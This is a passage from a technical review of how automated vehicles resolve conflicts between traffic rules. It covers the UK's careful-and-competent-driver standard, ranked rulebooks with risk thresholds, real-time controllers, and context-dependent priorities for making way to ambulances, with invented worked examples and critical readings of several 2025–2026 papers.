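Gerdes (2023) applies the duty of care to all driving in his latest statement of the argument, *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*. He argues that society has already decided how safe is safe enough for human drivers, who must act reasonably, keep a lookout and control their speed and motion. He says AV designers should adopt the same duty as their highest safety goal, with some freedom in how they translate "reasonable" into numbers. Unlike a crash rate, such a standard would count every illegal pass of a school bus as a failure.

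Britain is writing a similar standard into regulation. Its criminal law already defines careless driving as driving below the standard of a "competent and careful" driver, and dangerous driving as driving far below it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires AVs to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle qualifies. The government released a draft on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology trade body, supports the draft. BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers, reports that the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

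The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) uses the careful and competent driver as its standard. It describes this standard as higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It also reports that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of the phrase, and that participants in government workshops found it somewhat ambiguous. The government decided against a numerical target, partly because AVs have driven too little in Britain to provide the data. The draft instead describes good driving in ten principles, such as behaving predictably and responding safely to the emergency services. A planned United Nations regulation uses the same standard and could come into force in early 2027.

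Under the first of the ten principles, AVs should comply with traffic laws, speed limits and the Highway Code. Under the third, they should act in good time to avoid or minimise harm. The draft does not rank the principles, and it contains nothing like the four conditions for setting a rule aside. When a car crosses a solid line to avoid a child, an assessor could rely on the careful and competent driver standard, because any such driver would do the same. The standard helps less with the delivery van, since careful drivers probably differ over how long to wait before going round it.

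## How rulebooks rank the rules a car cannot all obey

Ford's list of options covers only imminent collisions, and Britain's ten draft principles are unranked. Rulebooks are a more general way to order norms. A rulebook is a set of ranked rules, each with a measure of how badly a trajectory violates it.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company then owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They wanted a single specification for traffic law, ethics and local driving culture, precise enough for regulators to adopt. nuTonomy used rulebooks in its cars, though the published examples are much simpler than the rules those cars followed. Three of the inventors, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli, extended the theory in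 a journal paper in February 2026. According to Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, the paper shows that logical rules, constraints and goals such as a short travel time fit into the same framework.

### Measuring and ranking violations

A rule in a rulebook is a function $r$ that gives each possible outcome $x$ a number, $r(x) \ge 0$. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation. The outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene as well as the car's own.

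How a rule measures violations affects what a car does when it has to break the rule. Suppose a speed-limit rule gives 0 to a car that stays below 45 km/h and 1 to any other. Once the car has to exceed the limit, it has no reason to slow down again, because its score cannot get worse. Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time above the limit by the highest excess speed, so that the car speeds as briefly and as little as it can. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes.

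Rulebooks fix a weakness of the defeasible logics that researchers have used for traffic law, which is that a defeated duty no longer applies. In a rulebook, a car that crosses a solid line for a good reason still scores worse the longer it stays over the line, so it returns to its lane as soon as it can.

A rulebook ranks its rules with a preorder, which allows two rules to tie or to be unranked against each other. The ranking must still be consistent, meaning that if rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each possible relation between two rules. Avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable surface and respecting the lane's direction rank equally. Property safety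 and animal safety are unranked against each other.

The ranking of rules produces a ranking of outcomes. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$, written $x \lesssim y$, if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-ranked rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

In other words, $x$ may do worse than $y$ on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. Censi and colleagues prove that these preferences never form a cycle, so a planner can always find an outcome that no other outcome beats.

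Two familiar methods are special cases of a rulebook. If every rule has its own place in a single list, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties. If all the rules have equal rank, the definition ranks $x$ above $y$ only when $x$ does at least as well on every rule and better on at least one. But engineers may merge rules of equal rank into one, and if they do so by adding them up with positive weights, the result is an ordinary weighted cost function.

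Minimum-violation planning is the search for the trajectory that least violates the ranked rules. Developers at nuTonomy first settled every open question of priority to get a complete order. The software then searched a graph of possible movements for the best path under that order.

Censi and colleagues prove that engineers can make three kinds of change to a rulebook without reversing any strict preference it already contains: ranking two rules that were not ranked against each other, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. A company could therefore start from an international rulebook and refine it for each country. The guarantee is of limited use, however, because an important new rule rarely belongs at the bottom. If a regulator adds a rule about stopped school buses near the top, the new rule can reverse earlier preferences, and engineers have to check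 the car's behaviour again.

### A pedestrian, a centre line and an oncoming car

A pedestrian steps into the road too close for the car to stop. The car can brake in its lane, swerve over the centre line, or swerve further, which leaves the pedestrian more room but brings the car within 30 cm of an oncoming vehicle. Wongpiromsarn mentions a similar case in Romania, where a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road.

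The numbers in this table are invented. The collision rule uses the square of the impact speed, the clearance rule measures how far the car's distance from the nearest road user falls short of 1.5 metres, and the line rule counts metres over the centre line. The last two rows give the total if a planner instead uses a weighted sum of the three violations.

| | Brake in lane | Swerve over the line | Swerve further |
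|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Centre line | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Cost with weights 1, 5 and 2 | 23.5 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| Cost with weights 1, 5 and 25 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 51 |

Suppose the rulebook ranks avoiding a collision above keeping clearance, and keeping clearance above staying within the line. The car rules out braking first, because it is the only option that leads to a collision. Both swerves avoid a collision, so the car compares them on clearance. The smaller swerve does better, so the car swerves just over the line.

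With the first set of weights, the cost function makes the same choice. In the second set, an engineer has raised the weight on crossing the line from 2 to 25, perhaps to stop the car from cutting corners on bends. The car now stays in its lane and hits the pedestrian at 4 metres per second. The mistake would be easy to miss in testing, because if the impact speed were 6 metres per second, braking would cost 43.5 and the car would swerve as it should.

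The rulebook avoids this because it compares collisions only with other collisions and line crossings only with other line crossings, so it needs no conversion between metres over a line and the square of an impact speed. Wongpiromsarn told Iowa State University that a single weight cannot express the idea that safety comes first. Unlike a hard constraint, a rulebook rejects no option in advance, even when every option causes harm. Censi and colleagues write that the car must then "keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option".

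The case against weights is weaker than this example suggests. An engineer who gave collisions a weight of 1,000 would get the rulebook's answer here and in nearly every similar case. A very large weight and a strict ranking give different answers only when two options differ very slightly on the top rule and a lot on the others, and a strict ranking is hardest to defend in those cases.

The answer also depends on which rules engineers include. The smaller swerve passes 1.1 metres from the oncoming car. Ford's principles would forbid it if passing that close breached the duty of care owed to the other driver. This rulebook gives uninvolved people no special protection, but Censi and colleagues show how to add some by ranking the rule against collisions that would be the car's fault above the rule against collisions that others cause. In their example, the car then hits an obstacle in its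 own lane instead of swerving into oncoming traffic. But if the obstacle is a person who stepped out without looking, this ranking would make the car hit the person to avoid scraping another vehicle's door.

### When a minute risk outweighs everything else

Under a strict ranking, lower rules matter only when trajectories tie exactly on the higher ones. Ties are common if the planner treats the future as certain, since many trajectories involve no collision. Once the planner works with probabilities, they hardly ever occur, because almost any movement slightly changes the chance of a collision. The top rule then determines nearly every choice, and a tiny difference in risk can outweigh any amount of delay, discomfort or lawbreaking.

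An example from Wongpiromsarn's March 2026 paper shows how badly this can go. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and pedestrians are walking on the sidewalk 25 metres ahead. Whatever the car does, there is a 0.1% chance that one of them will enter the road. If the car slows down, others may think it is letting them cross. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort both rank below these, but are not ranked against each other.

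| Trajectory | Chance that someone enters the road | Impact speed squared if so | Expected collision score | Metres out of lane | Speed lost (m/s) | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keep speed, move over | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

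If the planner ranks trajectories strictly by their expected scores, the collision rule eliminates all but the last two, and the lane-keeping rule then eliminates moving over, so the car brakes hard to a stop because people are walking on a sidewalk. It would do the same on every busy street, forcing the drivers behind it to brake hard too.

Ignoring small differences on the top rule, an obvious repair, makes the planner's preferences inconsistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner ignores differences in collision risk below one in a million. Three trajectories have risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in a million and delays of 20, 10 and 0 seconds. The planner ranks the second above the first, because their risks count as equal and the second is faster. It ranks the third above the second for the same reason. But it ranks the first above the third, because a difference of 1.2 in a million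 is large enough to count, so it has no best option.

Wongpiromsarn's solution is to compare each trajectory with a fixed threshold instead of with its rivals. For each rule, the designer chooses a risk measure $\rho$, which condenses the possible violations into one number, and a threshold $\gamma$, the highest acceptable risk. The score of a trajectory $\tau$ on that rule is then

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

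where $r_\tau$ is the uncertain violation. Every risk below the threshold scores zero, so acceptable trajectories tie and the lower rules can choose between them. Since each trajectory has its own fixed score, the preferences cannot run in a circle.

Suppose the designer uses the expected value and sets the collision threshold at 0.5. Slowing down gently scores 1.25, so it is eliminated, while the other three options score 0. The lane-keeping rule then eliminates moving over. That leaves braking to a stop and keeping speed. Keeping speed is better for both traffic flow and comfort, so the car drives on, as most people would.

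A threshold can produce the same behavior as the weighted penalties when the car is behind the parked delivery van. If delay ranks above crossing the line but counts only beyond a threshold of 40 seconds, the car crosses only when it expects the van to stay longer than that.

### What the thresholds cost

The designer now has to choose a risk measure and a threshold for every rule, and these choices can matter as much as the order of the rules. The usual risk measures are the expected value, the worst case, value at risk and conditional value at risk. Value at risk at 99% is the level that the violation does not exceed in 99% of cases. Conditional value at risk is the average violation in the worst 1% of cases. For the car that keeps its speed, value at risk is 0 because the chance of a collision is only 0.1%, while conditional value at risk is 22.5.

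Wongpiromsarn finds that each of the four trajectories can rank best under the same order of rules. The car keeps its speed if the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision. If not, the car brakes to a stop or moves over, depending on whether the designer tolerates a metre out of lane. It slows down gently if the designer uses the worst case with a threshold of at least 175 but below 225. Using the worst case is therefore not always cautious, because slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely in return for a slightly lower impact speed.

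The original problem also returns when no available trajectory meets the threshold, because the smallest difference in excess risk again outweighs every lower rule. Below the threshold, the planner makes the opposite mistake. A 0.09% chance of hitting someone and a 0.01% chance may both count as zero, and the car then takes the riskier trajectory if it is slightly smoother. A whole fleet would repeat that choice. A cost function with sensible weights would at least count the lower risk in favor of the safer trajectory.

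The approach also depends on predictions of how people will react to the car, such as the chance that a pedestrian takes slowing as an invitation to cross, and it is hard to compute. Earlier planning algorithms for rulebooks work here only if the designer uses expected values and each violation is a sum over the parts of a trip, so they don't cover the measures that give the most weight to rare disasters.

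*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, September 2026) addresses this with an algorithm that accepts any risk measure. The algorithm first completes the order of the rules, which the journal paper had shown can be done without contradicting the original rulebook. It then goes through the rules from the top, comparing trajectories only by their excess risk, the amount above each threshold. To search for the best trajectory, it divides the possible trajectories into boxes, tests the one at the centre of each box, and uses a limit on how quickly risk can change to bound the risk of the others in the box. It discards boxes that cannot contain the best trajectory and splits the widest of those that remain. If it runs out of time, it returns the best trajectory it has found, with a bound on how far that could be from the best possible.

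She tested it on a simulated motorway merge between two cars. Avoiding a collision ranked first, followed by not forcing the car behind to brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The software estimated the risk of each trajectory by simulating 200 versions of the traffic, in which the driver behind reacted promptly 45% of the time and not at all 10% of the time. The first trajectory it tried would have made that driver brake too hard. The algorithm found one that met the thresholds for the first three rules and was also more comfortable within 22 milliseconds, against a limit of 50.

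That budget excludes the time needed to estimate the risks, which is probably most of the work. The algorithm needed about 370 estimates per plan, which could require up to 74,000 simulated merges. Wongpiromsarn notes that engineers would usually replace the simulation with a neural network, but her guarantee does not yet account for the network's errors. The guarantee also depends on knowing how quickly risk can change, which she estimated for the merge from samples, adding a safety margin.

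This test shows how much a threshold can change a rule. The gap rule requires three seconds but allows a shortfall of two, so it counts as satisfied when the gap is down to about one second in the worst tenth of the simulations. The collision rule averages how deeply the cars overlap in the worst 5% of simulations and allows 1.5 cm, so it could still count as satisfied if one merge in 200 ended with a 15 cm overlap. These settings may be harmless for a demonstration, but anyone who read only the rules' names and order would expect a much more cautious car.

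### Faster search and a real-time controller

Completing the order makes planning easier, but it hides the choices that the original rulebook left open. A planner can instead compute every path that no other path beats, but the number of these can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a faster method that groups paths with similar scores and keeps one from each group. The designer sets a tolerance for each rule, such as 1%, and for every possible path, the method returns one that is at least as good within those tolerances.

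They tested it on randomly generated graphs and on a road map with 321,270 points and 794,830 connections. On the largest random graphs, it was more than a hundred times as fast as the earlier exact method, even with the tolerances set to zero. On the road map with four rules, the earlier method never finished within five minutes, while the new one finished all but the three largest problems. With a tolerance of 1%, it was up to 16 times as fast as a version of the earlier method that they had adapted to use tolerances.

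This is a large improvement, but some of the searches still took about a minute, and a planner that must react to a pedestrian has about a tenth of a second. The method therefore suits choosing a route better than avoiding a collision. The tolerances also do not solve the problem of tiny risks. In one example from Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, two paths differ by 0.1% on the top rule and by a factor of a million on the lower one, but the method treats them as equivalent and may return either. The researchers considered a definition that would prefer the path that does far better on the lower rule, but it breaks a consistency property the search depends on.

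Engineers at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, gave up strict priority in exchange for speed. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a controller that plans three seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Each tier has a slack variable, like the one Gerdes and Thornton used to soften a constraint, and the controller minimises

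$$J + \rho_1 s_1^2 + \rho_2 s_2^2 + \rho_3 s_3^2 + \rho_4 s_4^2, \qquad \rho_1 \gg \rho_2 \gg \rho_3 \gg \rho_4$$

summed over all the time steps. Here $J$ covers smooth driving and a weak pull towards a reference path, $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the violations in each tier, and the penalties $\rho$ range from about 100 million down to 1.

This is a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in efficiency can still outweigh a small loss of safety. Because the controller squares each violation, a safety violation of 0.0001 adds the same penalty as an efficiency violation of 1. Hajieghrary and colleagues say that their weights bias the controller towards the right priorities without guaranteeing them. A strict ranking would require several optimisations in every cycle, which they considered too slow.

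They tested the controller in simulation on 150 traffic scenes from Waymo's public data. Half the plans took less than about 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. The slow cases came mostly from difficult scenes where the very unequal penalties made the mathematics hardest, which supports Gerdes and Thornton's warning about penalties that differ by orders of magnitude. With a 90-millisecond limit, the slowest plan took 104 milliseconds, and about 12% of plans stopped before the solver had finished. An unfinished plan can be physically impossible, so the software uses only its first steering and acceleration commands and calculates where they would actually move the vehicle.

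To judge the driving, the team compared the controller with a replay of what the human driver had done in each scene. Two of the 25 scoring rules measured how closely the vehicle followed the human's path, so the replay scored 100% on them by definition and the controller scored about 10 percentage points lower. The team reported these two rules separately, which is reasonable because a car can take a different path and drive just as well. On the 16 rules about safety and traffic regulation, the average difference was only 0.04 points. But compliance fell by 2.3 points for the speed limit and by 2.1 points for staying on the drivable surface, mostly in scenes where the controller strayed furthest from the human's path.

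The test is also weak evidence about the norms that have caused trouble for robotaxis. Twelve of the 25 rules have no term in the controller, including those on stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks. The controller scored well on some of these mainly because the situations were rare in the data, and a rule counts as kept whenever it does not apply. One clear benefit is that the controller records in every cycle which rules it relaxed and by how much. According to this record, for example, the vehicle came closer to another road user than the controller's safe distance in about 2.5% of time steps.

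### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues think national regulators should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules after a public debate, and developers should fill in the rest. In Iowa State University's article, Slutsky gives the example of a law that puts avoiding harm to people or property first but lets each manufacturer decide whether keeping to the lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb. A manufacturer could add any priorities that don't contradict the law.

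This division of labour makes sense for lanes and kerbs. It also partly answers Gerdes's worry about accountability, because a legislature can debate an order of rules more easily than a set of weights. But Slutsky's top rule covers both people and property, so even if the law fixed the order, the formula inside that rule would have to determine how an injured child compares with a dented car. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could supply a rulebook for judging trips afterwards, and that designers could add the risk measures and thresholds for planning. In her example, the thresholds alone determine whether the car drives past the pedestrians or brakes to a stop, so a regulator that fixed only the order would leave that decision to the company.

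The public may not agree on an order either. Wongpiromsarn cites research in which people disagreed about the best way to drive. Someone would still need to settle these disputes if a rulebook were learned from people's preferences. A single order may also not suit both a school street and a motorway.

Leaving rules unranked is a reasonable way to handle such disagreement, but it only postpones the choice. Censi and colleagues describe a car approaching an obstacle much like the parked delivery van. The car can stay behind the obstacle, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Their rulebook puts getting past the obstacle first and does not rank lane keeping against clearance from the obstacle. This rules out staying behind but does not settle whether to squeeze past or cross. If the developer ranks lane keeping higher, the car squeezes past, close to where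 a delivery driver might step out. If clearance ranks higher, the car crosses the line. Both orders comply with the original rulebook, so without further instruction a planner could choose either path for an arbitrary reason, such as which one it examined first.

The gap also matters after a crash. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (2021) proposes rulebooks as the specification against which engineers check a planner, and Wongpiromsarn hopes courts will use them to decide whether a car followed the priorities that society had set. If the car squeezed past the van and hit the delivery driver, a court could not fault that choice under the official rulebook, which never ranked clearance above lane keeping. The court would have to rely on the duty of care instead, and ask whether the company had a good reason for the order it chose when it could have chosen either.

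## Priorities that change with the situation

One ranking of rules may not suit every situation, so several researchers have tried to let a car's priorities change as it drives. For example, an AV may be in the left lane of a city street, separated from the right lane by a solid line, when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The car can make way only by crossing the line. Nearly everyone would want it to do so, though they would want it to stay in its lane if there were no siren.

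The duty to make way for emergency vehicles is conditional. Drivers in both Britain and the United States must give way "when safe to do so", according to *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025). How drivers should make way also varies by country. In the test questions of *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), the correct answer is for a British driver to pull left if that is safe, an American to pull over to the right without blocking the intersection, and a Chinese driver to help form a corridor. NHTSA's July letter about first responders suggests that AVs do not yet handle such encounters reliably.

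### Reordering groups of rules

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that scores driving with rulebooks whose rules can change order. They collected 19 rules, from not hitting pedestrians to riding smoothly. Because 19 rules allow more than $10^{35}$ possible orders, they sorted the rules into seven groups: safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, precautionary measures, social interpretability (how predictable the car is to others), progress and passenger comfort. Every rule in a higher-ranked group outranks every rule in a lower-ranked one.

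An engineer adapts the rulebook to a new context by moving whole groups of rules up or down in priority. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above road compliance, so that it can drive against traffic. Social interpretability moves up at a busy intersection, where hesitation confuses people. Safety-enhancing rules and precautions matter more for a car with weak brakes, because it needs more room to stop.

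The 19 rules don't cover a car that has to make way for an ambulance, and the lane-keeping rule counts any time outside the lane as a violation, whether the line is solid or dashed. An engineer would have to add a rule, perhaps one that measures how long the car delays an emergency vehicle, and then decide where to rank it.

Chang and colleagues also fitted the order to human judgments. Their algorithm starts from a default order, tries swapping every pair of groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement with the judgments, and repeats until no swap helps. They used the public Reasonable Crowd dataset, in which people compared pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. They had to leave out progress and comfort because of the dataset's limitations, and they kept the safety-critical group at the top of the order.

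The default order agreed with the crowd's preference on 80.9% of the pairs. This is close to the best one could expect, since a typical member of the crowd agreed with the crowd's preference only about 84% of the time. When Chang and colleagues fitted a separate order to each scenario, agreement rose to 86%. In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car. The default order favours swerving to keep a distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had approached it. The fitted order for that scenario therefore ranks predictability above distance.

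Chang and colleagues conclude that human preferences depend on context. That is plausible, but the five-point gain is weak evidence for it. With one group fixed, the other four can be ordered in only 24 ways, and the algorithm searches for the best order for each scenario. The team appears to have measured agreement on the same judgments it used to choose the order, in which case the score could only rise or stay the same. The method also doesn't identify which features of a scenario made an order right for it, so it can't provide an order for a scenario that nobody has judged.

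An earlier design, *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024), uses a detector that activates the rulebook only when it finds a situation that may permit an exception. The software then reduces the weight of the overridden rule. A car that reordered its own priorities would need something similar to recognize when a siren requires a different order.

Chang and colleagues used the rulebook to score the two planners they tested, but the planners did not use it to drive. One was a simple rule-based planner that follows a given path, and the other was a network trained by trial and error in a simulator. The planners drove 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 based on Californian collision reports, while a search program varied details such as speed to find failures. The score, called the error value, is the sum of the weights of all the rules a planner broke,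 scaled so that 1 means it broke every rule. A rule with $m$ lower-ranked rules has a weight of $2^m$, so breaking it adds more to the score than breaking all the lower ones together.

| Scenarios | Average error, rule-based | Average error, trained | Runs with any violation, rule-based | Runs with any violation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 | 76.6% | 96.9% |
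| Ordinary, with a pedestrian | 0.124 | 0.161 | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 | 98.0% | 92.7% |

The rule-based planner did slightly better in ordinary traffic and much worse in near-accidents. The high violation rates mean little, because breaking any one of 19 rules counts as a violation and the program was searching for failures. Neither planner had to change its priorities, so the results also don't show how well either could do so. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) may provide a better test for the siren, since it simulates emergency vehicles at several levels. At one level the siren is off and other drivers carry on as normal, and at the next it is on and they change lanes where they can.

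### Handing the decision over

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, are more concerned with which value conflicts a car should settle by itself. They use "value conflict" to mean a situation in which every option compromises some relevant value. They analyse it as a conflict between the car's goals and those of an imaginary agent, E, whose goals express the moral and social obligations that the car should respect. E cannot stop the car, so the car can always disregard it.

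Each agent has goals, beliefs and possible actions, and designers can resolve a conflict by changing any of these. If the car fails to make way because it has not detected the siren, it needs better microphones. If it has detected the siren but cannot get clear, it needs another manoeuvre. If its designers programmed it never to cross a solid line, they have to relax that goal.

Rakow and Schwammberger (2023), in *Brake or Drive*, had already suggested that moral values could help a car rank conflicting traffic rules. The later paper adds a procedure in five steps for finding out what those values are:

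1. Developers start with a rough and cautious set of assumptions about people's values.
2. They model a typical encounter, giving each agent goals, beliefs and actions.
3. They search the model for situations in which the goals conflict.
4. They discuss these situations with the people affected, using simulations where helpful.
5. They revise the values and the model, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results match what people expect.

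The main example is a car that passes cyclists legally but too closely. Showing cyclists the same pass in different light and on different road surfaces might reveal that they also mind noise and splashing water. In the siren example, ambulance crews might explain that a car stopped halfway across the line is worse than one that keeps moving in its lane. A developer who relied on the traffic code could easily miss this.

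The results go into a value-aligned operational design domain (VODD). Besides the usual roads and driving conditions, a VODD specifies which goals the car may sacrifice for which others without asking anyone. It has conditions for entering, staying and leaving, each with a required level of confidence. In the paper's example, a car on a motorway may trade emissions, travel time and smooth traffic against each other. It may enter the domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds, and it may stay only while traffic is normal. If it is 85% confident that the trip will exceed the driver's limit of 20% extra travel time, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must exit within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

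When a conflict goes beyond the current VODD, the car switches to another one or hands the decision to a driver, a remote operator or an oversight system. Rakow and colleagues want the handover option partly because a German ethics commission advised against letting machines settle some conflicts. The car estimates the last moment an answer would still be useful, explains the conflict to whoever has to decide, and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives.

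A siren leaves little time for a handover. If an ambulance is 150 metres behind and doing 80 km/h while the car is doing 50, it catches up in 18 seconds. If a remote operator needs 30 seconds to answer, whoever wrote the fallback manoeuvre has already decided whether the car makes way. It would be better to give sirens their own VODD, in which the car may give up its lane without asking but must keep its distance from people. Rakow and colleagues have not built or tested any VODDs, so it is unknown how well this one would work.

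### A siren that changes what the car prefers

Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulated almost exactly this siren case. Active inference is a theory from the life sciences in which an agent chooses the plans most likely to lead to observations it prefers. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, updates it with every observation, and favours plans with a low "expected free energy":

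$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,p(o \mid c)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[p(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan, $o$ an observation, $s$ a state of the world and $c$ the context. Risk measures how far the observations the agent expects differ from those it prefers in that context. Ambiguity measures how unsure it would be of its observations even if it knew the state. A siren changes the agent's belief about $c$, which changes the preferences that guide its choice. Constant and colleagues compare this to preferring ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter.

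The simulated car drives to a decision point, where it can stay in the left lane or cross the line into the right lane. It can detect sirens, honking, and whether the line is solid or dashed. Other drivers honk if it crosses a solid line. The car has a strong preference against being honked at in every context. It has a mild preference for the right lane in normal conditions and a much stronger one in an emergency.

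Constant and colleagues ran seven conditions of ten decisions each, varying the lane line and the emergency. With a solid line and no emergency, the car stayed in its lane. If the line later became dashed, the car then crossed it. In an emergency, the car soon crossed the solid line despite the honking, and it crossed slightly later when the emergency began partway through. Its confidence in its plan stayed low until a siren made the context clear. The team suggests showing this confidence to other drivers with a coloured light on the roof.

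The car's belief changes by degrees. It starts with a 12.5% belief in an emergency, and the siren cue is correct 87.5% of the time in both contexts. Hearing one siren therefore raises the belief to

$$\frac{0.125 \times 0.875}{0.125 \times 0.875 + 0.875 \times 0.125} = 0.5$$

and a second siren raises it to 87.5%, if the context has stayed the same. Some invented values show how this affects the choice, leaving ambiguity aside. Suppose the right lane is worth 1 point normally and 6 in an emergency, and honking costs 3. With a belief $p$ in an emergency, crossing is worth $6p + (1-p) - 3 = 5p - 2$ points, so the car crosses once $p$ exceeds 40%. It stays in its lane at 12.5% and crosses after the first siren.

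A simulation this small can show that the mechanism works as designed, and that one cue can switch the governing norm without a separate program for emergencies. The team chose the preferences to produce this result, so it is not evidence that a car would drive well this way. The simulated world has four positions and two actions, with no pedestrians, no traffic to avoid in the right lane, and no ambulance beyond its sound. Constant and colleagues say the model suits only this task and does not learn from experience, and they offer it as a module for a larger system.

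The model also reduces the lane rule to the risk of being honked at, although a norm is supposed to hold even when nobody is there to complain. If a designer lowered the chance of honking to represent an empty street at night, the mild preference for the right lane could be enough to make the car cross the solid line without any siren.

### Whether the siren needs a new order

A siren may not require a car's priorities to change. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed order for conflicts between traffic rules. Pedestrian safety comes first, then keeping out of the way of emergency vehicles, then officers' instructions, traffic lights, signs and road markings. When there is no emergency vehicle, every trajectory satisfies the rule about them, so a solid line keeps the car in its lane. When an ambulance approaches, the same order puts that rule above the line, so the car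 crosses it to get out of the way.

Many apparent changes of priority can be rewritten this way. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework that adds layers of exceptions to a rule, so that a car may cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle if it does so cautiously. A car with weak brakes does not need to give distance a higher priority if the rule already bases the required distance on how quickly the car can stop. Chang and colleagues suggest that their pedestrian case might be solved by distinguishing a car that gets too close to a pedestrian from a pedestrian who gets too close to a car. This makes the rules longer, but engineers can see exactly what depends on what. Reordering priorities seems worthwhile mainly when one feature of a situation affects many rules at once, as dense traffic might.

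A fixed order of priorities can still be wrong. DriveCombo ranks emergency vehicles above police officers' instructions, so a car following its order would move over for an ambulance even if an officer had told it to stay where it was. Dutch law puts the officer's instruction above other rules. Ma and colleagues cite only Chinese traffic law for their order, but they use it to grade answers to questions about five countries. Human drivers still answered more than 98% of a sample of the questions correctly, which suggests that the order mostly matches their intuitions. The best of 14 AI models, GPT-5 Pro from 2025, correctly answered 44% of the questions about conflicting rules, and only 35% of those involving five rules. Newer models would probably do better.

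In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) tested ranked rules in a much fuller simulation. A trained network does the ordinary driving, and a second planner takes over if the network's planned path looks too risky or breaks a rule. By default, the car has right of way at an intersection. It loses right of way at a red light, or when an emergency vehicle approaches, even on green, but regains it if it is already inside the intersection.

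In 160 simulated runs, an ambulance or ordinary car ran a red light into the self-driving car's path. The rules reduced collisions with that vehicle from 48 to 5, but they also led to 7 crashes into objects such as trees and fences. A newer network without the explicit rules had only 8 crashes in total, so the benefit of the rules is unclear. The simulator also identified emergency vehicles for the software, and the system ran slower than real time. Its rules about road lines have no exception for sirens, so crossing a solid line would remain unacceptable even with an ambulance behind the car.

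### Overlapping, unforeseen and misperceived contexts

The three proposals represent context differently, and give different people the job of choosing which contexts count.

| Proposal | What a context is | Who decides which contexts count |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | A situation with its own order of rule groups | Engineers, who can fit the order to people's judgments |
| Rakow and colleagues | A domain with conditions for entering, staying and leaving | Developers, after consulting the people affected |
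| Constant and colleagues | A hidden state that the car infers from cues | Whoever builds the model |

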